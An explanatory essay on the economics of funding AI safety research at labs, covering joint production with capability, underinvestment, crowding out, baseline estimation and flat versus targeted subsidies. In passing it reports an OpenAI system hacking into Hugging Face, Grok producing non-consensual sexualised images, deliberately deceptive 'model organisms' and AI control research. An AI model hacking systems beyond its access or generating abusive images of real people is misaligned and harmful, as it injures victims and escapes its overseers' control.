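# Funding safety research at AI labs when the same work also advances capability

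## What a funder of safety research at an AI lab is buying

AI labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. Most of their researchers work on making the models more capable. Others work on making them less likely to cause harm, which is called AI safety research. Labs pay for this research from their own budgets. Governments and philanthropists fund safety research too, partly because they doubt that the labs will do enough of it on their own. The philanthropists include foundations and individual donors. For example, the forecasting institute Epoch AI has received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy and the donor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll of specialists on research priorities.

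When an outside funder pays a lab for safety research, the work often makes the lab's models more useful as well as safer. A more useful model earns the lab money, and it may bring dangerous capabilities closer. The funder can therefore end up paying for work the lab would have paid for anyway, or for advances the funder doesn't want. Economists encountered a similar problem long ago in farm policy, where governments that wanted hedgerows and mountain meadows ended up subsidizing milk production.

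### The economic terms

A market good is an output whose value the producer can collect by selling it, such as a chatbot subscription. A non-market good benefits people who do not pay the producer. For example, making a model less likely to help someone commit a crime benefits potential victims, who do not pay the lab for that protection.

An externality is a side effect, good or bad, that falls on people outside the transaction. The US Department of Agriculture gives farming as an example of both, since fields can protect the land around them from floods and their runoff can pollute the water.

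A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from enjoying it. National defence is the textbook example.

Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. If a lab has 40 people rating its model's answers and hires another, the marginal cost is that person's pay plus the cost of any computing the extra ratings require. Marginal cost can rise, for example when testers have found a model's obvious faults and must spend longer finding each new one.

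In joint production, one activity or set of shared inputs yields two outputs, so a change in one affects the quantity or cost of the other. In *The Multifunctionality of Agriculture*, Cahill gives the example of cattle on mountain pastures, which produce milk or beef along with a landscape that people value. Cattle in a lowland feedlot produce beef without that landscape, so the link holds only for some production. Cahill argues that when the outputs aren't linked, the best supplier of a non-market good such as the landscape is whoever can provide it most cheaply, farmer or not. Producing linked outputs together may cost less than producing them separately. Similarly, one reason to fund a lab rather than a university is that the lab already has the models, chips and staff.

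The OECD study *Multifunctionality* sets out three questions for such cases, in order: how tightly the outputs are joined, whether the market fails to supply the unpriced one, and whether that output is a public good and, if so, what kind. The answers determine whether anyone should intervene and how.

### One training method, two products

Training on human feedback is an example of joint production inside a lab. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, teaches a language model to predict the next word on a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI narrowed this gap in GPT-3, its large model at the time. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several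 answers to the same request from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, it made things up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

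The main feedback run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second). The contractors preferred the output of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment (making models act as people intend) was better value than training larger models, a conclusion a company could have reached for commercial reasons alone.

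### Why a lab does too little

A lab that cares about profit adds safety work until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. It would be better for society if the lab continued until the next unit cost as much as it was worth to everyone. Suppose a month of testing costs $1 million, saves the lab $600,000 in lawsuits and lost customers, and spares outsiders $2 million of harm. The lab skips the testing, although the total benefit is 2.6 times the cost.

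Part of the gap comes from harm to third parties. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that lets people make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the cost of developing the product does not reflect. The incentive to prevent harm is weakest where the damage is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and catastrophic risks may well be all three until they happen.

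Another part comes from safety being a public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) write that a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but cannot capture the whole benefit, so each company or country has reason to wait for others to pay. The chips, money and specialists used in safety research are rival, since two teams cannot use the same chip at once, but any number of teams can use the resulting knowledge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research combines such spillovers with large upfront costs, which is the usual argument for public research grants. Tests of AI systems have the same problem. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), the maker of a good benchmark bears the expense while regulators, buyers and other researchers share the benefit, and the expense recurs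 because better models outgrow old tests.

The public-good argument applies to the lower risk that safety research brings, since no one can be excluded from that benefit, but it doesn't always apply to the technique itself. A lab can keep a safety technique secret, at least for a while. Blomquist and colleagues also note that governments may want to withhold safety tools that are closely tied to capabilities. A funder who wants the knowledge to be a public good too has to get it published.

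Would a lab do enough if all the benefits went to its paying customers? Perhaps not even then. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms lose money when the model errs, for example by giving customers unqualified legal advice. The provider can prevent some errors with extra safety training, which helps every firm at once, but it recovers only the part of the gain that it can win in bargaining over fees. Under subscription fees, and provided that the firms still do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider's chosen level of safety training is a fraction

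φ^(1/(1−ρ))

of the level that would maximise the industry's profit. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its training data transfer to the firms' tasks, both between 0 and 1. If each is one half (an illustration), the provider does a quarter of what the industry as a whole would want. The firms would gladly pay for more between them, but one-to-one bargaining gives them no way to do so.

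Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, and the model's main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers. The quarter is therefore a shortfall in commercial safety alone and excludes harm to outsiders. But competing firms in the model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an edge over the rest. It is reasonable to presume that a lab that supplies models to others underinvests in safety, but less reasonable to presume the same of every company that uses AI.

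Some research has a negative private return for the lab. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggests that labs may avoid studying or publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. A lab might turn down such a project even if a funder covered its full cost.

### Safety research and capability research

Capability research and safety research are easiest to tell apart by their purpose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) defines capability research as training stronger models and testing better methods. Safety research aims to make those models less likely to cause harm. Both compete with paying customers for the same computing power, or compute. In Gan's starting scenario, a lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

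*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Those harms include bias and invasions of privacy as well as catastrophes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only research that makes large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. A funder has to choose between these scopes, because a grant for "AI safety" in the broad sense could go entirely to fairer hiring software, which may be worth funding but does little for someone worried about engineered pandemics. The non-market good that matters most in what follows is a lower risk of serious harm.

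Even with the scope settled, the line between safety and capability research stays blurred, because a funder pays for the effects of the work, whatever its purpose. Delaney and colleagues recall that human-feedback training began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful to users, and they see "no clear boundary" between the two kinds of research. One respondent to the *Expert Survey* worried that research on forecasting new AI capabilities, which would give warning of dangerous ones, could also help people build them. Some safety measures also need advanced capabilities to work at all. How often safety work advances capability is an empirical question, and a funder needs some way to check it for each project.

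### Three kinds of safety work

For a funder it helps to sort safety work by who would pay for it.

Commercial safety work is safety work that customers pay for because it prevents harm to them. For example, a law firm that uses a language model to summarise contracts wants one that does not invent clauses. Labs have a strong incentive to do this work, and their published research is consistent with this. Of 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, Delaney and colleagues classed 31 as improvements to human feedback, more than in any other category.

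Mixed safety work serves both customers and the public. For example, training a model to refuse to help with misconduct protects the possible victims and the company that offers the model. The company will pay for some of this work, roughly up to what the scandals and fines it avoids would have cost.

Non-market safety work has almost no market value, and sometimes its value is negative. For example, machine unlearning suppresses a model's abilities in a dangerous field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that it can effectively make models safer but sacrifices some legitimate uses of the same abilities, which makes the product worse for customers with those uses. Delaney and colleagues name other areas that they did not expect labs to become much more interested in. These include the safety of many AI systems interacting, and "model organisms",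 small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them. The three areas on their list accounted for 3 of the 80 papers. Their count is more than two years old and covers only published work. Labs have commercial reasons to keep useful safety methods to themselves, so the count probably understates commercial work more than the rest.

A single technique can fall under more than one heading. The 2022 version of InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even when the result might harm someone else, and OpenAI's researchers had chosen to allow this. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. Human-feedback training in that form was mostly commercial safety work. If the lab tells raters to reward refusals of dangerous requests, the same method yields mixed work. If the model then refuses enough to annoy paying users, the training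 starts to look like non-market work. The headings therefore apply to the project, including its instructions to raters, rather than to the method.

### The funder's aim and the ways to target a subsidy

The aim throughout is the most risk reduction per dollar, net of any harm from faster capability. In symbols, the funder wants the largest value of

(R − H) / D

where R is the harm that the extra safety research prevents, H is the harm that comes from capability arriving sooner, and D is what the funding costs. To illustrate, a $10 million grant that prevents $30 million of expected harm and adds $12 million through faster capability returns $1.80 per dollar. If H exceeds R, the project does damage at any price. R counts only research that the money brings about, so commercial safety work, which the lab would mostly do anyway, tends to score badly even when it is excellent.

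H is hard to measure, and whether it is positive or negative is debatable. In Gan's model, faster capability research leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of danger. It also shortens the time spent at each level, which leaves fewer opportunities for an accident there.

A flat subsidy makes none of these distinctions and pays the same for every unit of an activity, regardless of who does it or whether they would have done it anyway. Cahill thought blanket support for farm prices or revenues was very unlikely to deliver the right landscapes in the right places at a reasonable cost. A targeted subsidy pays for only some units, and a funder can choose them in three ways, which can be combined.

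Targeting by recipient means paying only selected labs. A funder might choose labs with a good safety record, or let an auditor decide. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a modelling study, considers a scheme in which an outside body examines each developer's spending plans. Developers that meet a safety threshold would receive a subsidy on all their spending, including capability research.

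Targeting by output means paying for safety and not for capability. Ideally, a funder would pay for results, such as a measured fall in the rate at which a model helps with dangerous requests. But inputs are easier to observe, and the same study models cheaper inputs for safety programmes alone. In farm policy, the OECD's *Public Goods and Externalities* found that most measures likewise target farm practices, inputs and infrastructure rather than the environmental results that governments want. Joint production limits this kind of targeting. Cahill observes that in farming, if the outputs are tightly joined, even a payment aimed at the environment will have some effect on production. Similarly, when a lab is paid for less toxic answers and uses human-feedback training to get them, the training can also make its chatbot more saleable.

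Targeting by increment means paying only for work above a baseline, the amount the lab would do without the funder's money. If a hypothetical lab would spend $50 million a year on safety research unaided and now spends $60 million, the funder contributes only to the last $10 million. The lab knows its baseline better than the funder does and has an incentive to understate it, because the funder would then cover more of the lab's ordinary budget.

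## Estimate what the lab would do without the money

A lab has limited money, computing power and specialist time, and it can use each of them to make models safer or more capable. If the last $1 million of safety research earns $1.1 million, in contracts won and lawsuits avoided, while the last $1 million of capability research earns $1.5 million, a lab that wants profit moves money to capability. It drops its least valuable safety project, then one worth a little more, while the extra capability projects get steadily worse. It stops when the last dollar earns the same in both uses. In symbols, the lab divides a fixed budget between safety spending s and capability spending c so that

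∂π/∂s = ∂π/∂c

where π is its profit. The baseline is the value of s that satisfies this equation.

Harm to outsiders affects π only if it also hurts the lab, through a court, a regulator or the press. The baseline also depends on how profitable capability research is. If a breakthrough doubles that profit, a lab with a fixed budget cuts its safety research, even though the danger is no smaller.

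Delaney and colleagues sorted the commercial gains from safety research into reputation, regulation and usefulness. Research on honesty rates well on these criteria because a model that invents fewer facts could open up markets such as medical diagnosis. Research on model organisms, which are models made deceptive on purpose, rates poorly because it could alarm the public and prompt new rules. A court might also be more likely to find a company negligent if the research showed that it knew how its product could fail.

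*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar tilt in corporate safety research, which concentrates on alignment and testing before release and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Experts, however, seem to see the largest gap in research on catastrophes. In a survey of machine learning experts cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the examples of such research included more everyday failures, such as biased decisions, the same share wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". This is consistent with a market that neglects catastrophes more than everyday errors, though the survey measured opinions, not budgets.

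What a lab would do without the money can change within months, so a funder who estimates it just before a scandal will probably set the baseline too low for the months after. In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, began making sexualised images of real people without their consent. *Why AI safety should be for profit* puts the output at over 4.4 million images in nine days, 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women, and attributes xAI's response entirely to financial and legal pressure. In 2026 an OpenAI system hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident gave labs a stronger commercial reason to invest in safety and security, and Roon, an OpenAI researcher, seemed "spooked", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues, by contrast, that the bet on safety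 mattering to users, regulators and investors has failed.

### Who pays for safety along the supply chain

A lab that sells access to its model earns money from safety because its customers will pay more for a safer model. In Tsoy's economic model, one provider sells access to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell.

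A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data, k is the firm's own and ρ is again the transferability of the provider's data. The cost of preventable mistakes is b, β measures how quickly more data prevent them, and a covers everything else.

Each firm has a target for k + n^ρ and collects only what the provider has not supplied. Suppose a travel agency wants its chatbot trained on the equivalent of 10,000 safety examples, and the provider's data are worth 3,000 to it. The agency then collects 7,000. If the provider's contribution rises to 5,000, the agency cuts its own to 5,000 and the chatbot is no safer.

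Who should receive a subsidy therefore depends on whether the lab's customers still do their own safety training. If they do, paying the lab to do slightly more saves the customers money but leaves the total amount of safety training unchanged, while subsidizing the customers raises the total. If the lab does so much that the customers have stopped, subsidizing the lab raises the total. A funder who wants fewer everyday errors should find out which case applies before paying the lab for more.

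Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety to gain an edge over rivals, but it also lowers their profits, which gives them less reason to invest in anything. When more firms enter the market, each wants to spend less on safety, but the provider has more reason to invest because its training helps more customers.

Tsoy also compares the result with the level that would maximise market welfare, which is consumers' benefit from the products plus all the companies' profits. The firms overshoot that level if

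γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With γ at 0.5 it takes eight firms, and with γ at 0.8 it takes three. In such a market the provider still does too little as long as the firms do some safety training themselves. If the provider has taken over all the training, it may do too much or too little, depending on its bargaining power and on how fiercely the firms compete.

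Counting harm to consumers does not always raise the ideal level of safety. More safety training prevents accidents, but it also makes the product cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of it and the extra sales lead to some accidents. The preventive effect is larger when training can prevent most of the harm.

A law that shifts part of the firms' existing liability to the provider also leaves safety training unchanged, because the provider raises its fee. New liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the costly mistakes. Otherwise it mainly reduces profits, which weakens the incentive to invest.

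Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, which is reasonable for commercial safety work but not for machine unlearning.

### Does outside work displace the lab's own?

Some people in AI safety apply the same reasoning to research that outsiders do or pay for. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Labs buy some safety work for commercial reasons, such as protecting their brands and avoiding lawsuits and regulation.
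2. They buy it until the last dollar would earn as much in capability research.
3. If an outsider does part of that work, the lab no longer has to pay for it.
4. The lab spends most of what it saves on capability.
5. Labs do not buy work with little commercial value, so an outsider who does such work displaces nothing.

If this is right, a donor who funds work that a lab would have produced within a few months anyway achieves almost nothing, and may slightly speed up capability research. The donor would do better to fund ambitious long-term alignment research, methods for verifying an AI treaty, or political advocacy.

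Critics doubt that labs have much commercial interest in safety, since they have a stronger incentive to release the next model as soon as possible. The Grok case supports this view. But if labs fund little safety work themselves, outside money would displace little of their spending, which strengthens the case for outside funding.

Another objection is that outside work may be a poor substitute for the lab's. A company needs a model that appears to do what users want, which is not quite the same as a model that does it. Two teams can both study honesty and produce different things. Let σ be the amount of its own safety work that a lab can skip for each dollar of outside work, and let f be the share of any free dollar that the lab puts into safety. Each outside dollar then raises total safety research by

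1 − (1 − f)σ

dollars. With f at 0.1 (an illustration), outside work that fully replaces the lab's adds 10 cents per dollar. Work that replaces half as much adds 55 cents, and work the lab has no use for adds the whole dollar.

Outside research may be becoming a closer substitute for research inside the labs. AI companies do a growing share of safety research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. *Brainrot* (2026) adds that academic research has moved in the same direction as industry's, because companies have the money, the computing power and much of the talent. Although this is an impression rather than a measurement, it should make a funder wary of assuming that a university project differs from what labs already do.

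Funded work can have some value even if it only replaces work the lab would have done anyway. Researchers who gain experience on today's models may later work on more dangerous ones, and people who care about catastrophic risk may notice problems that a commercial team would ignore. The formula leaves out both benefits.

Proponents of the displacement argument also describe a slower process that could cancel the benefit of research the lab would never have done itself. Visible failures worry companies and governments, which then do more about safety until the failures become rarer and the worry fades. Research that prevents an embarrassing incident might therefore also prevent the regulation that would have followed it. This is plausible but a weak reason to refuse a grant. It relies on governments responding to accidents with good policy, and its proponents accept that the response can be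 late, too strong or too weak. The accidents also do harm in the meantime.

A lab might also respond to outside safety work by building more dangerous models, much as some drivers go faster in safer cars. *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes this from crowding out, in which the lab cuts its own safety work. In the paper's simple model, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is safety work done by outsiders. The lab values survival at C + k, where a positive k means it prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing C = S − k. For example, if k is 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises C from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61 to 47 percent.

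That result depends on the formula chosen and on the assumption that the lab is holding back out of fear. One reader replied that labs show little restraint now, so safety work can't reduce it much. The modeler agreed but thought there was a good chance that labs would show more restraint once AI systems offered much larger benefits and posed much larger risks.

### Fixed budgets and fixed standards

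The baseline also depends on how a lab chooses between safety measures. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two situations in which a lab picks the measures that reduce the most risk for the usefulness they sacrifice. In one, the lab shares the funder's worries but is in a hurry, perhaps because a rival is a year behind and the lab thinks the rival catching up would be disastrous. In the other, safety-minded staff bargain with the company, for example by threatening to quit. The company agrees to give up a fixed amount of usefulness, and the staff choose which safety measures to adopt in exchange.

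Under these conditions, a lab achieves more safety when safety techniques cost less. A lab in a hurry may also spend more on safety as its capability grows, if each further advance is worth less to it. A breakthrough that makes capability research more profitable has the opposite effect, so a funder cannot assume that a lab's success will lower its baseline safety spending.

Labs choose safety measures differently when the pressure comes from people who don't share the lab's beliefs. Outside assessors need arguments that will persuade their audience, and regulators have to pick measures in advance that they can verify, so the lab adopts whatever satisfies them. Redwood Research suggests that a measure's political feasibility, including how easy it is to explain and check, may then predict its adoption better than its safety benefit per dollar. It expects both kinds of situation to occur.

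A grant's effect is likely to depend on whether the lab has a fixed safety budget or a fixed standard to meet. If staff have won a fixed budget, the grant can add to it, provided they hold the company to the deal. If the company is aiming at a fixed standard, such as passing an assessment, the grant helps it get there, and it can cut its own spending by about as much. To find out which case applies, a funder can look at what the lab did the last time safety work became cheaper. A lab with a fixed budget will have done more of the work, while a lab with a fixed standard will have spent less.

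### A grant compared with a match

In a hypothetical example, a lab spends $400 million a year on safety research and puts 10 percent of any extra unrestricted money into it. A funder gives the lab $50 million that it may spend only on safety. The lab uses the grant to pay for safety research it was already funding, which frees the same amount of its own money. It puts $5 million of that back into safety and spends $45 million elsewhere. An auditor would find that the whole grant went to safety research, but the lab's total safety spending has risen by only $5 million.

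The condition on the grant makes no difference until the grant exceeds everything the lab would choose to spend on safety, about $444 million in this example. A narrower condition can make a difference with a much smaller grant. If the lab spends nothing on the risks of AI systems interacting, a $50 million grant for that topic cannot replace existing spending on it, though the lab might still cut back related projects that the new work partly replaces.

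A match works through the price. If the funder adds 25 cents to every dollar the lab spends on safety, the lab gets $1.25 of research for $1, so a dollar's worth costs it 80 cents, a cut of 20 percent. How much more it buys depends on its price elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity for each 1 percent fall in price. At an elasticity of 0.5, safety spending becomes

$400 million × 0.8^(−0.5) ≈ $447 million

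and the funder pays a fifth of it.

| | $50m grant | 25-cent match |
|---|---|---|
| Total safety spending | $405m | $447m |
| The lab's own spending | $355m | $358m |
| Funder's outlay | $50m | $89m |
| Added safety spending | $5m | $47m |
| Outlay per added dollar | $10.00 | $1.89 |

The match still pays for a lot of work the lab would have done anyway. The funder could avoid much of that cost by paying only for spending above a baseline, as some tax credits do, but it would have to know the baseline.

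The elasticity is the least certain number here. In Tsoy's model, the elasticity of a firm's safety target with respect to the cost of data is 1/(1 + β), so an elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, where doubling the safety data halves the preventable errors. A lab's research budget may respond quite differently. At an elasticity of 1, the match would add $100 million of safety spending at a cost of $100 million. If the lab ignored the price and put 10 percent of the money it saved into safety, the match would cost $10 per added dollar, the same as the grant. On these assumptions, the match does at least as well as the grant.

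### What public-good theory predicts

In the best-known economic model of private giving, crowding out can be complete. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, studied people who each decide how much to give to a public good while taking the others' gifts as given. Applied to safety research, a lab has wealth w, spends x on itself and gives g, and others give G₋. The total is G = g + G₋, so the lab's budget is

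x + G = w + G₋

Now suppose a government taxes the lab $1 and spends it on safety research. On the right-hand side, w falls by $1 and G₋ rises by $1, so the sum is unchanged. The lab faces the same choices as before, so it picks the same total G and spends $1 less of its own money on safety. A philanthropist's dollar comes from outside, so the right-hand side grows by $1. G then rises by the share of an unrestricted dollar that the lab would put into safety, which is 10 percent in the grant example.

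The result holds only while the lab is still contributing, because a lab that spends nothing on a topic has no spending to cut. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian found that small transfers between contributors leave the total unchanged, but larger ones change who contributes and so change the total.

The theory is less settled for subsidies such as a match. *Do Government Subsidies Increase the Private Supply of Public Goods?* (Andreoni and Bergstrom, 1996) compares three models. Tax-financed subsidies to contributors definitely increase the supply of the public good in the first model, but in the other two, contributors change their behavior in ways that cancel the subsidy's effect. Andreoni and Bergstrom base their practical conclusion on the first model and argue that governments can use such subsidies to increase the supply.

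Research on charities suggests that earmarked money raises spending on its purpose, but by less than the full amount. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, showed that government grants only partly displace private donations if givers care about their own gift as well as the total. Someone who enjoys giving $100 to a hospital won't stop just because the state has given $100 too. Studies of actual donations have also found partial displacement, but Andreoni and Payne (2003) proposed a different explanation for it: charities put less effort into raising money once they have a government grant. They examined this using the tax returns of 534 social service and 233 arts organisations from 1982 to 1998. A lab's safety team might likewise argue less hard for its share of the company's budget once it has outside money.

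Barbieri and Malueg showed that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to, or more than one for one. A lab knows far more than a funder about what it would have spent, so the funder can't get a reliable estimate from theory alone.

The evidence from charities probably overstates how much a grant would add to a lab's safety spending. A donor may enjoy giving, whereas a company's finance department has little reason to care whose money paid for a project. But a lab that has hired a safety team and announced its work can't easily dismiss the team the same year. A funder should therefore expect some of the grant to add to safety spending at first, and less of it later, when the lab draws up new budgets.

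### Ways to estimate the baseline

Past safety spending is the easiest baseline to start with, but a lab can lower it by delaying projects until the grant begins. It can also exaggerate the later increase by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety. Even if the lab is honest, growth can make the baseline too low. If the lab's whole budget doubles every year, a funder who uses last year's safety spending will take credit for an increase that would have happened anyway. Measuring safety as a share of the total, as Anthropic has done, adjusts for growth, but a lab can change the share by changing what it counts as safety.

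A funder can study a lab's published papers without the lab's cooperation. *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a forum post on Delaney and colleagues' count of 80 papers, notes that counting misses the quality of the papers and overlooks useful work in other forms. Counting can also miss whole teams. The count included no papers on the safety of interacting AI systems, although Google DeepMind had a team on game theory and interacting agents and had published a test suite for cooperation called Melting Pot. A lab that wants a funder to pay for work on a topic can also choose not to publish its papers on that topic.

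A funder can instead reason from the lab's incentives, as Delaney and colleagues did alongside their count. They also found no papers on AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it is inclined to, but they did not list it among the areas that labs were likely to keep neglecting. A funder who relied on the count alone would have set both baselines at zero. Incentives are harder to manipulate than records, but a lab can play down the commercial value of its proposal, so it helps to ask the lab's customers what they would pay for the result. Delaney and colleagues did not consider the values of a lab's staff and leaders, which could raise the true baseline.

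A funder can compare the lab with similar labs that have no grant. If their safety spending grows by 30 percent and the funded lab's grows by 40 percent, the grant may explain the difference. But there are few such labs, and they differ in many ways besides funding. They can also use the funded lab's published results, and a lab that hopes for a grant next year has a reason to hold back on safety spending now.

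Internal budgets give more direct evidence of what the lab would do without the grant. A funder can ask for the safety plan that managers approved before they knew about the grant, along with the projects they rejected. This works best the first time, because managers can later reject good projects expecting the funder to pay for them.

A lottery gives the most direct estimate for individual projects. The funder draws up a shortlist of good proposals, pays for half of them at random and tracks what happens to the rest. If, for example, labs paid for 12 of 20 losing projects themselves, about 60 percent of the winning projects would probably have happened without the grant. A lab can distort the estimate by holding its losing projects until the next round. The funder could bar those projects from reapplying for two years, which would discourage waiting but leave some good research undone.

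## Choose between a flat and a targeted subsidy

Estimating a baseline takes effort, and the lab may dispute the estimate. A funder can avoid both problems by paying a flat subsidy. The cost of doing so depends on how well the work already sells and what else the funder could do with the money.

### One activity with two kinds of value

Suppose a lab runs safety tests on chatbots that businesses have built with its model. Each test earns the lab a price p. It also gives outsiders a benefit v, which is the value of their lower risk of harm minus any harm from faster capability. The lab cannot produce one kind of value without the other, so the funder cannot pay for them separately.

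The marginal cost of a test is kq, where q is the number of tests and k measures how quickly the cost rises. A lab that wants profit stops when one more test would cost more than it earns:

kq = p, so q = p/k

With a flat subsidy of s per test, the lab receives p + s for each one and stops at

q = (p + s)/k

The subsidy therefore adds s/k tests.

For example, let k be 1, p be $100 and s be $20. The lab runs 100 tests without the subsidy and 120 with it. The funder pays $20 on all 120 tests, which comes to $2,400, or $120 for each of the 20 added tests.

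Of that money, $2,000 goes to tests the lab would have run anyway, and $400 goes to the 20 new tests. The marginal cost of the new tests rises from $100 to $120, so on average they cost $10 more than customers pay. The lab needs $200 to cover this shortfall and keeps the other $200 as profit.

| What the funder pays | Outlay | Outlay per added test |
|---|---|---|
| $20 for every test | $2,400 | $120 |
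| $20 for every test above 100 | $400 | $20 |
| The exact shortfall on each new test | $200 | $10 |

The lab runs 120 tests in each case. The funder can rarely pay the exact shortfall, because it would have to know both the baseline and what each further test costs the lab.

### When the funder's money is costly

If a funder could move money to a lab at no cost to anyone else, the flat and incremental payments would be equally efficient. The lab earns an extra $20 for the next test under either one, so it runs the same number of tests with the same staff and computers. The extra $2,000 under the flat payment goes from the funder to the lab's shareholders, so society is no poorer. The best rate for both payments is s = v.

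In practice, a dollar of subsidy costs society more than a dollar, because a government has to raise it through taxes, which discourage work and investment, and a philanthropist has to give up another grant. Let L be this extra cost per dollar. If L = 0.3, each dollar paid to the lab costs society $1.30.

The subsidy adds s/k tests worth v each to outsiders. Those tests cost s²/2k more to run than customers pay for them. The funder's outlay is s(p + s)/k under a flat subsidy and s²/k under an incremental one. The net benefits are therefore

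flat: [vs − s²/2 − Ls(p + s)]/k

incremental: [vs − s²/2 − Ls²]/k

Each is largest where a small change in s makes no difference, which gives

best flat rate = (v − Lp)/(1 + 2L), or zero if v is at most Lp

best incremental rate = v/(1 + 2L)

The illustration below keeps k at 1 and p at $100 and sets v at $50.

| Cost of funds | Best flat rate | Outlay | Net benefit | Best incremental rate | Outlay | Net benefit |
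|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | $50.00 | $7,500 | $1,250 | $50.00 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| L = 0.3 | $12.50 | $1,406 | $125 | $31.25 | $977 | $781 |
| L = 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $25.00 | $625 | $625 |

At L = 0.5 the funder should not offer a flat subsidy, even though each extra test would be worth $50 to outsiders. A flat subsidy of $1 per test would add one test, but the funder would also pay $1 for each of the 100 existing tests. At 50 cents of extra cost per dollar, those 100 payments add $50 in extra costs, which cancels the benefit of the added test. An incremental subsidy avoids those payments, so some positive rate is always worth offering.

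The formulas count a dollar of extra profit for the lab as a dollar of benefit to society, which many philanthropists would dispute. If the funder puts no value on the lab's profits, and L is zero, the best flat rate falls to (v − p)/2 and the best incremental rate to v/2. In the illustration, that means either no flat subsidy or an incremental subsidy of $25 for each test above the baseline.

The better subsidy therefore depends on which of the three kinds of safety work is being funded. Commercial safety work has a high price and a modest value to outsiders, so v is often below Lp and a flat subsidy wastes money. For non-market safety work, p is near zero, so nearly every unit is above the baseline and the two subsidies are almost the same. The funder can pay a flat rate and skip estimating the baseline. If the work reduces sales, as machine unlearning can, the rate must first make up the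 loss. A subsidy of $25 per unit buys nothing when each unit costs the lab $30 in lost business. The choice is hardest for mixed safety work, where the lab already does a fair amount and outsiders would benefit from much more.

All this assumes that the subsidy doesn't change the price of a test, which is less plausible if the lab has few competitors. *Comparing the Effects of Subsidies on Target Goods* (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Wey, 2025) analyzes three types of government subsidy for buyers of goods such as heat pumps and solar panels: a fixed sum per unit, a percentage of the price, and a sum that shrinks as the price rises. The three are equally cost-effective under perfect competition. With a monopoly seller, the percentage subsidy is the least cost-effective, because it grows when the seller raises the price, and the shrinking subsidy is the most cost-effective. A funder who helps businesses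 buy tests from a dominant lab should therefore avoid paying a percentage of the bill.

### The case for one flat rate

An incremental subsidy saves money only if the funder can estimate the baseline reasonably well. In the example, a funder who guesses 90 tests instead of 100 pays $600 rather than $400, which is still a quarter of the cost of the flat subsidy. Guessing too high is worse. The 20 extra tests cost the lab $200 more than its customers pay for them. If the funder sets the baseline at 111, the lab receives only $180 for running 120 tests, so it ignores the offer and runs 100. A funder who is unsure should therefore guess low.

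The lab can also lower the baseline by running fewer tests. Suppose it expects the funder to use this year's number of tests as next year's baseline. Cutting 10 tests costs the lab $50 in profit this year but brings it an extra $200 next year, so the cut is profitable, while outsiders lose the protection of 10 tests this year. A flat subsidy gives the lab no such reason to cut tests.

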